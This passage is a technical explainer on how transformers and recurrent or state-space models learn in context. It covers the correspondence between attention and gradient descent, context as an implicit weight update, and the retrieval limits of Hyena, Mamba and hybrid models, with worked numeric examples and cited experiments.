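These experiments trained models directly on regression problems. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues later studied models trained only to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models are, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023). In each sequence, a fixed rule turned each vector into the next, and the rule differed between sequences. A model can learn the rule by treating each pair of neighbours as an example. The sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) used earlier. With 4 as the query, the prediction is 4 after one gradient step and 6 after two, while the true next number is 8.

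To take such a step, attention needs each position to hold both an element and the one before it, but each token contains only its own element. An earlier layer therefore has to copy the preceding element into each position, as a previous-token head does for an induction head. Like an induction head, the learning layer then uses the preceding element as the key, the position's own element as the value, and the current element as the query.

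An induction head and a step of gradient descent can give identical outputs. Suppose each word has its own vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the dot product of two words is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. In "cat sat mat cat", pairing each word with the next gives (cat, sat), (sat, mat) and (mat, cat). One gradient step of size 1 on these pairs predicts "sat" after the last "cat", as an induction head would. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a special case of learning by gradient descent. The two mechanisms differ when the vectors overlap. A rule fitted to the sequence 1, 2, 4 can produce 8, but an induction head can't because it only copies from the sequence.

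The 2022 experiments provide evidence for the copying layer. A two-layer attention model received inputs and labels as separate tokens. Its loss eventually matched that of one gradient step, not two, as expected if the first layer only pairs each input with its label. Shortly before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output began to depend strongly on the neighbouring token. Training took about ten times as long as with ready-made pairs. Training failed when both layers used linear attention, so the first layer used softmax attention instead.

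In the sequence experiments, von Oswald and colleagues could recover the preceding element almost perfectly from the output of the first layer of a trained seven-layer transformer. Elements further back were much harder to recover, except in tasks where the model needed several past elements to work out the hidden state. The researchers conclude that training on next-element prediction produced a "mesa-optimizer", an optimisation process inside the model. The same mechanism could learn new tasks from examples in the prompt. This partly answers the concern that researchers had trained the earlier models specifically to do regression, although the sequences were still much simpler than text.

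Both accounts require a copying layer, so finding one doesn't favour either. Removing a previous-token head would disrupt both an induction head and a gradient step. The prefix-matching score can't distinguish the two accounts either, because it tests only exact repetition. Some heads that researchers classify as induction heads might therefore perform a more general calculation on tokens with related vectors.

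With a causal mask, examples can't attend to later examples, so a layer corrects each label using only part of the prompt, and stacked layers no longer perform ordinary gradient descent. In the doubling example, the second layer would predict 4.74 instead of 4.5, which happens to be closer to 6. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, masked layers perform a form of online gradient descent, which updates on one example at a time and may not reach the best solution if the step size never shrinks. Von Oswald and colleagues give an alternative construction for masked models, in which most layers prepare the inputs so that a single gradient step at the end comes close to the least-squares solution.

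### How far the construction is from a real transformer

Ordinary attention applies a softmax to the scores, which changes the result. In the doubling example, the softmax turns scores of 3 and 6 into weights of 0.05 and 0.95 on the two labels, so attention returns 3.9. Unless the output matrix rescales the result, it can never exceed 4, the larger label.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head couldn't match a gradient step on their regression problems, but two heads came much closer. For small scores s, the exponential is about 1 + s, so each head computes roughly the linear result plus a constant, and subtracting one head from the other removes the constant. Training produced approximately this cancellation. The cancellation relies on the scores averaging to about zero, which is a reasonable assumption for inputs spread evenly around zero but not for the doubling example.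 Even with two heads, the layer did not easily reach the loss of gradient descent.

One could also treat the softmax as part of the learning algorithm. Kernel methods replace the dot product between two inputs with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, such as the exponential of the dot product. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify by gradient descent with such a kernel.

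Softmax attention can also concentrate on one token, which lets it avoid some errors that linear attention can't. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) studies regression problems in which the model must first find the relevant input by its content. It proves that linear attention of any fixed depth keeps making avoidable errors on these problems at a constant average rate, however wide the layers or long the context. A real transformer may need the softmax for finding and copying, even if linear attention is better at simple regression.

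Few language tasks are linear, but von Oswald and colleagues show that a gradient step can also fit a nonlinear function if an MLP first transforms the inputs. They tested this with sine waves of random height and phase, giving the model ten points on each. A trained transformer behaved almost identically to a network that combined a trained MLP with one explicit gradient step.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, question whether the constructed weights are realistic. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The construction also averages the loss over the examples, so its output matrix has to change with the number of examples. GPT-J kept its ability to learn in context while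 its weights changed steadily over a stretch of training, so the ability can't depend on one exact set of weights.

The argument about zeros is the weakest of the three. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices affect the output. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream can fill a sparse matrix with nonzero numbers without changing what the layer computes. Many sets of weights could therefore implement the same step, which also weakens the argument from GPT-J. A softmax already averages over tokens, so it might supply the missing division by the number of examples. These replies keep the hypothesis possible, but they aren't evidence that language models work this way.

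### Tests on pretrained language models

Shen and colleagues distinguish two claims. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task, which the constructions prove for regression. The second is that the equivalence holds for any transformer trained on natural data and any well-defined task. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, so they tested it directly.

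Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions on a news classification task varied considerably across ten orders of the same eight examples. They also varied more than after fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can depend on order. This rules out an exact equivalence with ordinary batch gradient descent. It is less of a problem for a version with masked attention, because stacked masked layers generally depend on order too, and a model can also use information about position.

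Shen and colleagues then gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples and tested it without them in the prompt. They compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. These tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between runs of in-context learning with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed many more examples. Its accuracy on the news task rose from 42% with eight examples to 69% with 512, which was comparable to in-context learning with only a few.

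These results count strongly against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the language model. They are less relevant to the account of von Oswald and colleagues, in which gradient descent updates a small model inside the activations, not the language model's own weights. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate such a model by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, and again found a gap. But they acknowledge that they couldn't search all possible internal models, and call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

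The capitals task suggests another limit, because a gradient step on word vectors wouldn't retrieve "Cairo" from the model's weights. For "Egypt:", it would predict a mixture of the capitals in the examples, weighted by how similar Egypt is to their countries. The examples might still help to fit a representation of the task that later layers could use like a function vector, but this wouldn't be regression from countries to capitals. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

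In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) extend the comparison to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that weights its updates by reward. They consider prompts that contain a model's earlier answers with a score for each, and prove that suitable attention weights can similarly combine the answers in proportion to their scores. The correspondence concerns the direction in which the model's internal vectors move, and is exact only under simplifying conditions. Like earlier constructions, the proof doesn't establish that pretrained models have such weights, so Kaneko and Baldwin measure the strength of the correspondence empirically.

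### Context as a change to the next layer's weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe a different connection between prompts and weights, one that holds for ordinary softmax attention and needs no special weights. Let a be the attention layer's output at the query without the context, and a_C its output with the context. An MLP then multiplies this output by its first matrix, W. The context has exactly the same effect as removing it and adding the following matrix to W:

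```
ΔW = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / (aᵀ a)
```

Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives W a_C, because aᵀa cancels. For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), with a = (1, 0) and a_C = (1, 1). With the context, the MLP's first result is W a_C = (3, 3). The formula gives ΔW the rows (1, 0) and (3, 0), so W + ΔW has the rows (3, 1) and (3, 3), and multiplying it by a also gives (3, 3).

ΔW is a rank-1 matrix, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. It has the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix for which W + ΔW reproduces this result. Residual connections require a further correction, which Dherin and colleagues also derive. They stress that the model never computes ΔW and that changing the weights is only mathematically equivalent to what the model does.

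The identity has the same weakness as the earlier formula that turns any function into an input-dependent matrix, because computing ΔW requires a_C, which already contains everything attention took from the prompt. The identity also holds for untrained networks and when a recurrent network replaces attention, so it doesn't explain how attention extracted the useful information.

Dherin and colleagues also write the changes produced by successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this follows from algebra, since any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way if the loss is chosen to fit. The loss has independent meaning only in special cases. With linear attention and suitable weights, for instance, the loss is the squared error on the examples, and the result is again the gradient step of von Oswald and colleagues.

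Their experiments on linear regression provide some evidence beyond the algebra. As the prompt grew, the implicit changes reduced the error about as quickly as fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two kinds of change pointed in similar directions. The implicit changes shrank with more examples when the network used attention, but remained unstable in a recurrent network. Since the identity holds for both networks, this difference must come from how each one processes the examples.

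Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the identity to current language models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* and checked it on Gemma 3 and Falcon. In one test, they removed the prompt, a request for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot, and computed new weights for each token of the answer. At high numerical precision, the modified Gemma model chose the same tokens as the original. At lower precision, it matched 87.5% of them, or all of them with a more stable version of the formula.

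The algebra guarantees that the changes can take the form of gradient steps, though Goldwaser and colleagues cite that form as a reason the changes are not merely algebraic rearrangements. They also write, in discussing limitations, that the equivalence doesn't imply that the transformer runs this learning algorithm. The identity works equally well for the Mars prompt, which contains no examples to learn from, so it describes every use of context and can't distinguish learning from following an instruction.

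ΔW also differs from an ordinary weight update because it changes with the query. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all later inputs, and so does linear attention when it stores the examples in Σ y_i x_iᵀ. With a softmax, generally no single change works exactly for every query. Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for an approximate one in a one-layer transformer trained on regression. They computed the exact changes for up to 100 queries and fitted one fixed change to all of them. As they fitted it to more queries, the fixed change worked better on new ones, and its error approached that of the original model with the prompt. In this simple setting, one learned update came close to matching the prompt's effect.

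## Whether in-context learning needs attention

Some newer architectures compute their mixing matrix from the input, as attention does, but more efficiently, while others mix positions the same way for every text. Comparing both kinds with attention tests whether in-context learning requires an input-dependent mixing matrix, or attention in particular. Researchers developed these architectures mainly to reduce the computation and memory that attention requires. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, and a model generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

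### Hyena's gates and filters

Poli and colleagues built Hyena from two cheap operations. A long convolution mixes positions using a learned filter that can span the whole text, and a gate multiplies the number at each position by another number computed from the input. With two gates, a single channel (one number per token) works like this:

```
z_t = g_t · (h₁ * v)_t
y_t = q_t · (h₂ * z)_t
```

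Here v, g and q are projections of the input, h₁ and h₂ are the filters, and * stands for convolution. In matrix form, the layer is

```
y = D_q S₂ D_g S₁ v
```

D_q and D_g hold the gates on their diagonals. S₁ and S₂ hold the filters, which are the same for every text, so the matrix depends on the input only through the gates. The layer doesn't need to compute the full matrix, because a fast Fourier transform can do each convolution in roughly L log L steps for L tokens.

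Gates and filters can reproduce the attention pattern of an induction head. Suppose the input is "cat sat mat cat" and one channel is reserved for the word "cat". The gate g is 1 right after a "cat" and 0 elsewhere, so g = (0, 1, 0, 0). Hyena can compute this gate because its projections include a short convolution over neighbouring tokens. The gate q is 1 wherever the current word is "cat", so q = (1, 0, 0, 1). If the filter h₁ leaves the values unchanged and the filter h₂ adds up everything so far, the output at the last "cat" is the value of "sat". But this construction needs separate channels for every word that might be a key, which is practical for a vocabulary of 30 words but not 50,000.

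Without the gates, only fixed filters remain. S4, an influential state-space model, is of this type. State-space models summarise the past in a state of fixed size and update it at every token:

```
s_t = A s_(t−1) + B u_t,   y_t = C s_t
```

In S4, training fixes A, B and C, so the token at position j contributes to position i with the weight C A^(i−j) B, which depends only on distance. If A is 0.9 and B and C are 1, a token three places back has a weight of 0.729 in any text.

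Poli and colleagues tested two-layer models on associative recall, where the model is given a key and must return the value paired with it earlier in the sequence. They used a vocabulary of 30 tokens and very long sequences. GSS is a state-space model with one gate, and RWKV is a recurrent network.

| Sequence length | Hyena | Transformer | GSS | RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 100.0% | 32.4% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
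| 64,000 | 100.0% | 26.7% | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| 131,000 | 97.2% | did not fit in memory | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The transformer's low scores must come from a failure of training, since two attention layers can implement an induction head at these lengths. The task also needs less memory than it seems to, because even if all 30 tokens were keys, storing their values would take only about 150 bits at any sequence length.

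On ordinary text, Hyena nearly matched a transformer with 355 million parameters, with a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1, while using about a fifth less computation. Putting three examples in the prompt raised its average score on eight language-understanding tasks from about 42% to 49%. GPT-Neo, a transformer of similar size, improved from 44% to 49%. Much of Hyena's gain came from one task, where its score rose from 1.1% to 26.7%. Its near-zero score without examples suggests that it mainly learned from them how to format its answers.

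### Mamba as implicit attention

Mamba, a later state-space model, computes A, B and C from the current token. The weight of token j at position i is then

```
α_ij = C_i (A_i A_(i−1) ⋯ A_(j+1)) B_j
```

*Differential Mamba* (Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani, 2025) gives the resulting table, which has zeros above the diagonal like a masked attention matrix. If every A in the earlier example is 0.9, the weight three places back is 0.729. But if a token in between marks a new topic and its A is 0.1, the weight falls to 0.081. The product of the vectors C_i and B_j acts like the comparison of a query with a key. Mamba therefore compares pairs of positions, but it has no softmax to sharpen the result, and every token in between can weaken it.

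*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) extends the matrix to the whole Mamba block, including its gates, short convolutions and normalisation, and derives similar matrices for two other recurrent architectures, RWKV and Griffin. The paper counts a layer as attention only if its matrix depends on the input, which excludes S4. Some steps in the derivation use a kind of rewriting that works for almost any function. The formulation helps show which tokens affect an output, but having such a matrix doesn't mean Mamba can use it as well as attention can.

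Schneider and colleagues suspect that Mamba gives too much weight to irrelevant tokens, partly because it lacks a softmax. To correct this, they compute two Mamba blocks and subtract a multiple of one's output from the other's. In a 12-layer model, this lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 20.4 to 20.0, and they report better retrieval. Applying the subtraction only to the core state-space layers did not help.

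### Learning in context without attention

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, trained 13 architectures on small synthetic tasks. The architectures included two transformers, three older recurrent networks, two convolutional networks, and newer designs such as S4, Hyena, Mamba and RWKV. The main tasks were associative recall, linear regression and sorting points into clusters. Each prompt contained a new problem so that the models couldn't memorise answers.

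All 13 architectures learned the easiest version of each task, including S4 and a network of "lightweight" convolutions, whose mixing weights are the same for every text. Data-controlled mixing therefore isn't strictly necessary for in-context learning. A fixed filter can bring several examples together at one position, and the nonlinear layers that follow can then respond to their content.

The models differed widely on the hardest versions of the tasks. The transformers, Mamba, Hyena, H3, RetNet and RWKV did best on recall with 31 examples, the most that any training prompt contained. Only the transformers, Mamba and RetNet were nearly perfect on regression, matching ridge regression. Older recurrent networks did well only with a few combinations of training settings. Both the transformers and the state-space models had trouble with prompts longer than those in training. The models were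 small, so their rankings are weak evidence about current language models, but the experiment showed that models without attention can learn in context.

Even a plain MLP can learn in context if it receives the whole prompt at once. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024), Tong and Pehlevan found that with enough computation, MLPs came close to the lowest possible error on in-context regression, as transformers did. But the MLPs failed to learn in context at all when the prompt had more than a few dozen examples. Such an MLP needs separate weights for every position in the prompt. It also mixes information from all positions, and it is data-controlled in the broad sense that includes ReLU layers. The result is therefore stronger evidence that in-context learning doesn't need pairwise comparison than that it doesn't need data control.

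*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such results. Training minimises the sum of the losses at all positions. The lowest possible loss at each position is the conditional entropy of the next token given the tokens before it, which doesn't rise with more context if the statistics of the text are the same at every position. So if a network predicts about as well as possible at every position, its loss must fall as the context grows wherever the added context is informative, even if the network has no attention.

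Suppose each text is a series of flips of a coin with its own bias, and all biases are equally likely. After k heads in n flips, the best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is (k + 1) / (n + 2). For large n, the loss from using this estimate is about 1/(2n) nats higher than the loss from knowing the bias, so the excess loss halves whenever the number of flips doubles. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from many such coins, and their losses followed the predicted curves. The transformers were learning each coin's bias in context because predicting the flips well requires it.

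In another experiment, each text followed "Mr." with either "Dursley" or "Wonka" throughout, with filler words in between. The name is unpredictable the first time it appears, so the best possible loss on it is 0.69 nats, falling to zero on later occurrences. A two-layer transformer learned the task, and its loss curve showed the bump that Olsson and colleagues associated with induction heads. A GRU, a recurrent network from before transformers, has no attention and so can't form an induction head, but it also improved abruptly and reached almost the same loss as the transformer at every position.

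An abrupt gain in the use of context is therefore not specific to induction heads, which weakens one of the arguments from the phase change. However, this task only requires the network to store which of two names appeared. The GRU also has gates that depend on the input, so its success isn't evidence against data control. The theoretical argument describes what a nearly optimal predictor must do on text like its training data, but it doesn't show whether a given architecture can become one, or at what size.

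### The limits of a fixed-size state

Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 arbitrary key-value pairs, then asks for the value of one key. If each value is one of 8,192 (2¹³) possibilities, it takes 13 bits to store, and all the values together take 13,000. A recurrent model reads the list before the question, so its state must hold all 13,000 bits by the end of the list to be able to answer for any key. Attention stores a key vector and a value vector for every token, so its memory grows with the list.

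A state of 128 by 128 numbers with 16 bits each holds 262,144 bits, so storage alone wouldn't rule out this example. Reading one value back without interference from the others is harder. Many recurrent layers store pairs by adding v kᵀ to a matrix S, where v is the value and k the key, and read them with S q, where q is the query. This is linear attention in recurrent form. If the keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and their values are 10 and 20, S becomes (22, 16). Using the first key as the query returns 22 instead of 10, because the keys overlap.

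Some newer layers, such as DeltaNet, erase what the state already returns for a key before writing the new value:

```
S_new = S − β (S k − v) kᵀ
```

With β = 1, the state after both pairs is (18.4, 11.2). The second key now returns exactly 20, but the first returns 18.4. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this update is a gradient step on the squared error, so the layer explicitly implements the learning algorithm discussed for attention. More steps would help here, but a matrix that reads keys of length d can store at most d independent associations exactly. Softmax attention can separate the same two keys by making the scores larger. If the query is (10, 0), the scores are 10 and 6, the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the output is 10.2.

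Copying shows the memory limit most clearly because a model has to retain the whole input. A random string of 1,000 letters contains about 4,700 bits, and no smaller state can distinguish all such strings. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while fixed-state models can't copy more than their state can hold. In their experiments, transformers also learned copying more efficiently and generalised better. Pretrained transformers did far better than pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving text from the prompt.

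### Why Hyena passed the easy test

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu, Poli and colleagues, 2023) trained 17 language models and found that Hyena did not match attention on real text, even though it can solve associative recall over 131,000 tokens. The paper separated out "recall" tokens, which complete a word pair that appeared earlier in the text but was rare in training. These are similar to the tokens that HAPAX leaves out of its loss. The table gives perplexity for models with around 360 million parameters.

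| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Long convolutions, no gates | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |

Recall tokens make up 6.4% of the text but account for 82% of the average gap between attention and the gated models. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. On other tokens, RWKV was slightly better than attention.

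Adding gates to fixed convolutions improves recall, from 13.27 to 3.83 in Hyena's case, and improves other predictions too. Replacing the gated convolutions with attention improves recall further but has little effect on other predictions. Hyena and attention are both data-controlled, so the remaining difference in recall must come from something more specific than data control.

Arora and colleagues trace Hyena's weaker recall to its fixed filters, which don't change with the input. In real text, a model often has to look up several things in one passage, at varying distances, and fixed filters have to cover all of those distances in advance. Earlier tests didn't reveal this problem because they had only one lookup, at a fixed position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens, so a model could have more channels than there were possible keys.

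Multi-query associative recall is a harder test, with many questions at varying positions and a large vocabulary. Models built from gates and fixed convolutions provably need wider vectors to solve it as the sequence grows, while attention can solve it with a constant width. A convolutional model outperformed the transformer overall, and closed more than 80% of the gap on recall tokens, when fewer than 10% of its layers were given an operation whose look-back distances depend on the input, such as attention restricted to repeated word pairs. The operation relied on a rule that marks exact repeats, which shows the model where recall is needed, but prototypes that learned these positions also closed the gap.

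Mamba's transitions depend on the input, so it avoids Hyena's problem, but it still has to store everything in a fixed-size state. Arda and colleagues also compare attention with a broad class of such models on their content-lookup problems, where one of R possible keys identifies the relevant input. Softmax attention needs vectors whose dimension grows only with log R, because many vectors with small overlaps fit in few dimensions and the exponential suppresses the wrong matches. Recurrent models with input-dependent transitions in their first layer need a state that grows roughly in proportion to R.

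Their experiments with practical models are consistent with this. As R rose from 8 to 128, the smallest transformer width that reached 80% of the best possible improvement stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly. The transformer without softmax stayed far below the 80% level, as did Mamba-2 with fixed transitions and a simpler way of writing to its state.

When the relevant input is always the same number of tokens back, the advantage shifts to state-space models, which need less memory because a short convolution can fetch the input and a small state can accumulate what the model has learned. In a test with a delay of 16 steps, the smallest successful transformer used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest successful Mamba-2. Attention is better at finding an item by its content, but in-context learning also requires other things.

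### Models that keep a few attention layers

Many recent language models combine attention with recurrent layers such as Mamba, and most of their layers are recurrent. Jamba has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer, Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Granite 4.0 uses attention in only four of its 40 layers.

Wang and colleagues trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, using six kinds of recurrent layer and varying the share of attention layers. The table gives average accuracy on six standard language tasks and on RULER, a set of tests that includes finding facts in long texts. The RULER averages cover only four of the six kinds of recurrent layer.

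| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Language tasks | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| No attention layers | 47.2% | 25.6% |
| 24 | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| 12 | 47.8% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 48.0% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 47.9% | 39.7% |

A full transformer scored 42.3% on RULER, so one attention layer in four recovers most of the difference. The share of attention layers hardly affects scores on the language tasks, which the models answered without examples. The type of recurrent layer also affects recall. With one attention layer in four, Gated DeltaNet, which controls what it forgets, scored slightly above the transformer on recall. RetNet, whose memory fades at a fixed rate regardless of the text, had almost no recall even with attention layers added.

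Removing attention from a trained hybrid model does more damage than training a model without it. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention from two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. With only 15% of their attention heads, however, the models retrieved almost perfectly and kept 84% of their score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These models had learned to rely on attention for retrieval, so the total failure doesn't show that recurrent layers can't retrieve.

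The number of attention heads can be even smaller. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B that keeps the 20 attention heads most important for looking up key-value pairs and replaces the other 492 with state-space heads. Removing heads one at a time from this hybrid showed that 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 state-space heads.

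Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, but later work on other hybrid models finds that recurrent layers are also directly involved. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and Granite models a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for one value. When they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn, the model showed no sign of retrieval until they included the 20th of its 32 layers, an attention layer. But removing only the first recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less in every model where they tried it, even though all the attention layers were intact.

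The recurrent layers just before that attention layer determine what it looks for. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They took the output of these layers at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into the model's run on the other. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97 to 99% of cases. Copying only the layers' recurrent state had the same effect in 99% of cases. Further tests showed that these layers mainly affect the attention layer's query and have little effect on its keys. This resembles composition through queries in an induction circuit, except that a recurrent layer supplies the query.

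Removing the same recurrent layers did not reduce Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy in the main test, because later attention layers could still find the answer. In Granite's 1-billion-parameter model, removing them reduced accuracy to zero. Zeng and colleagues also replaced these layers in Granite with those from a similar-sized Qwen model, using only linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 92% with the replacement layers and 1% without them. The two model families evidently learned similar ways of preparing a lookup, even though their recurrent layers work differently.

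Hybrids can outperform attention alone. *Retrievit* (2026) reports that they learned to retrieve n-grams from less data than transformers or state-space models and generalised better to longer sequences, though transformers remained best at retrieving by position. The last result seems to contradict Arda and colleagues, but they tested retrieval at a fixed distance, whereas the position task in *Retrievit* requires a two-step lookup.

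Most of this evidence concerns answers that are already in the prompt. For few-shot tasks that also draw on knowledge from training, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) looked for function vectors in state-space and hybrid models. In both hybrids, adding the vectors to the output of the attention layers had the strongest effect, whether the tasks relied on stored knowledge or on the prompt. But the middle layers of a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention layers, also played a significant role in the stored-knowledge tasks.
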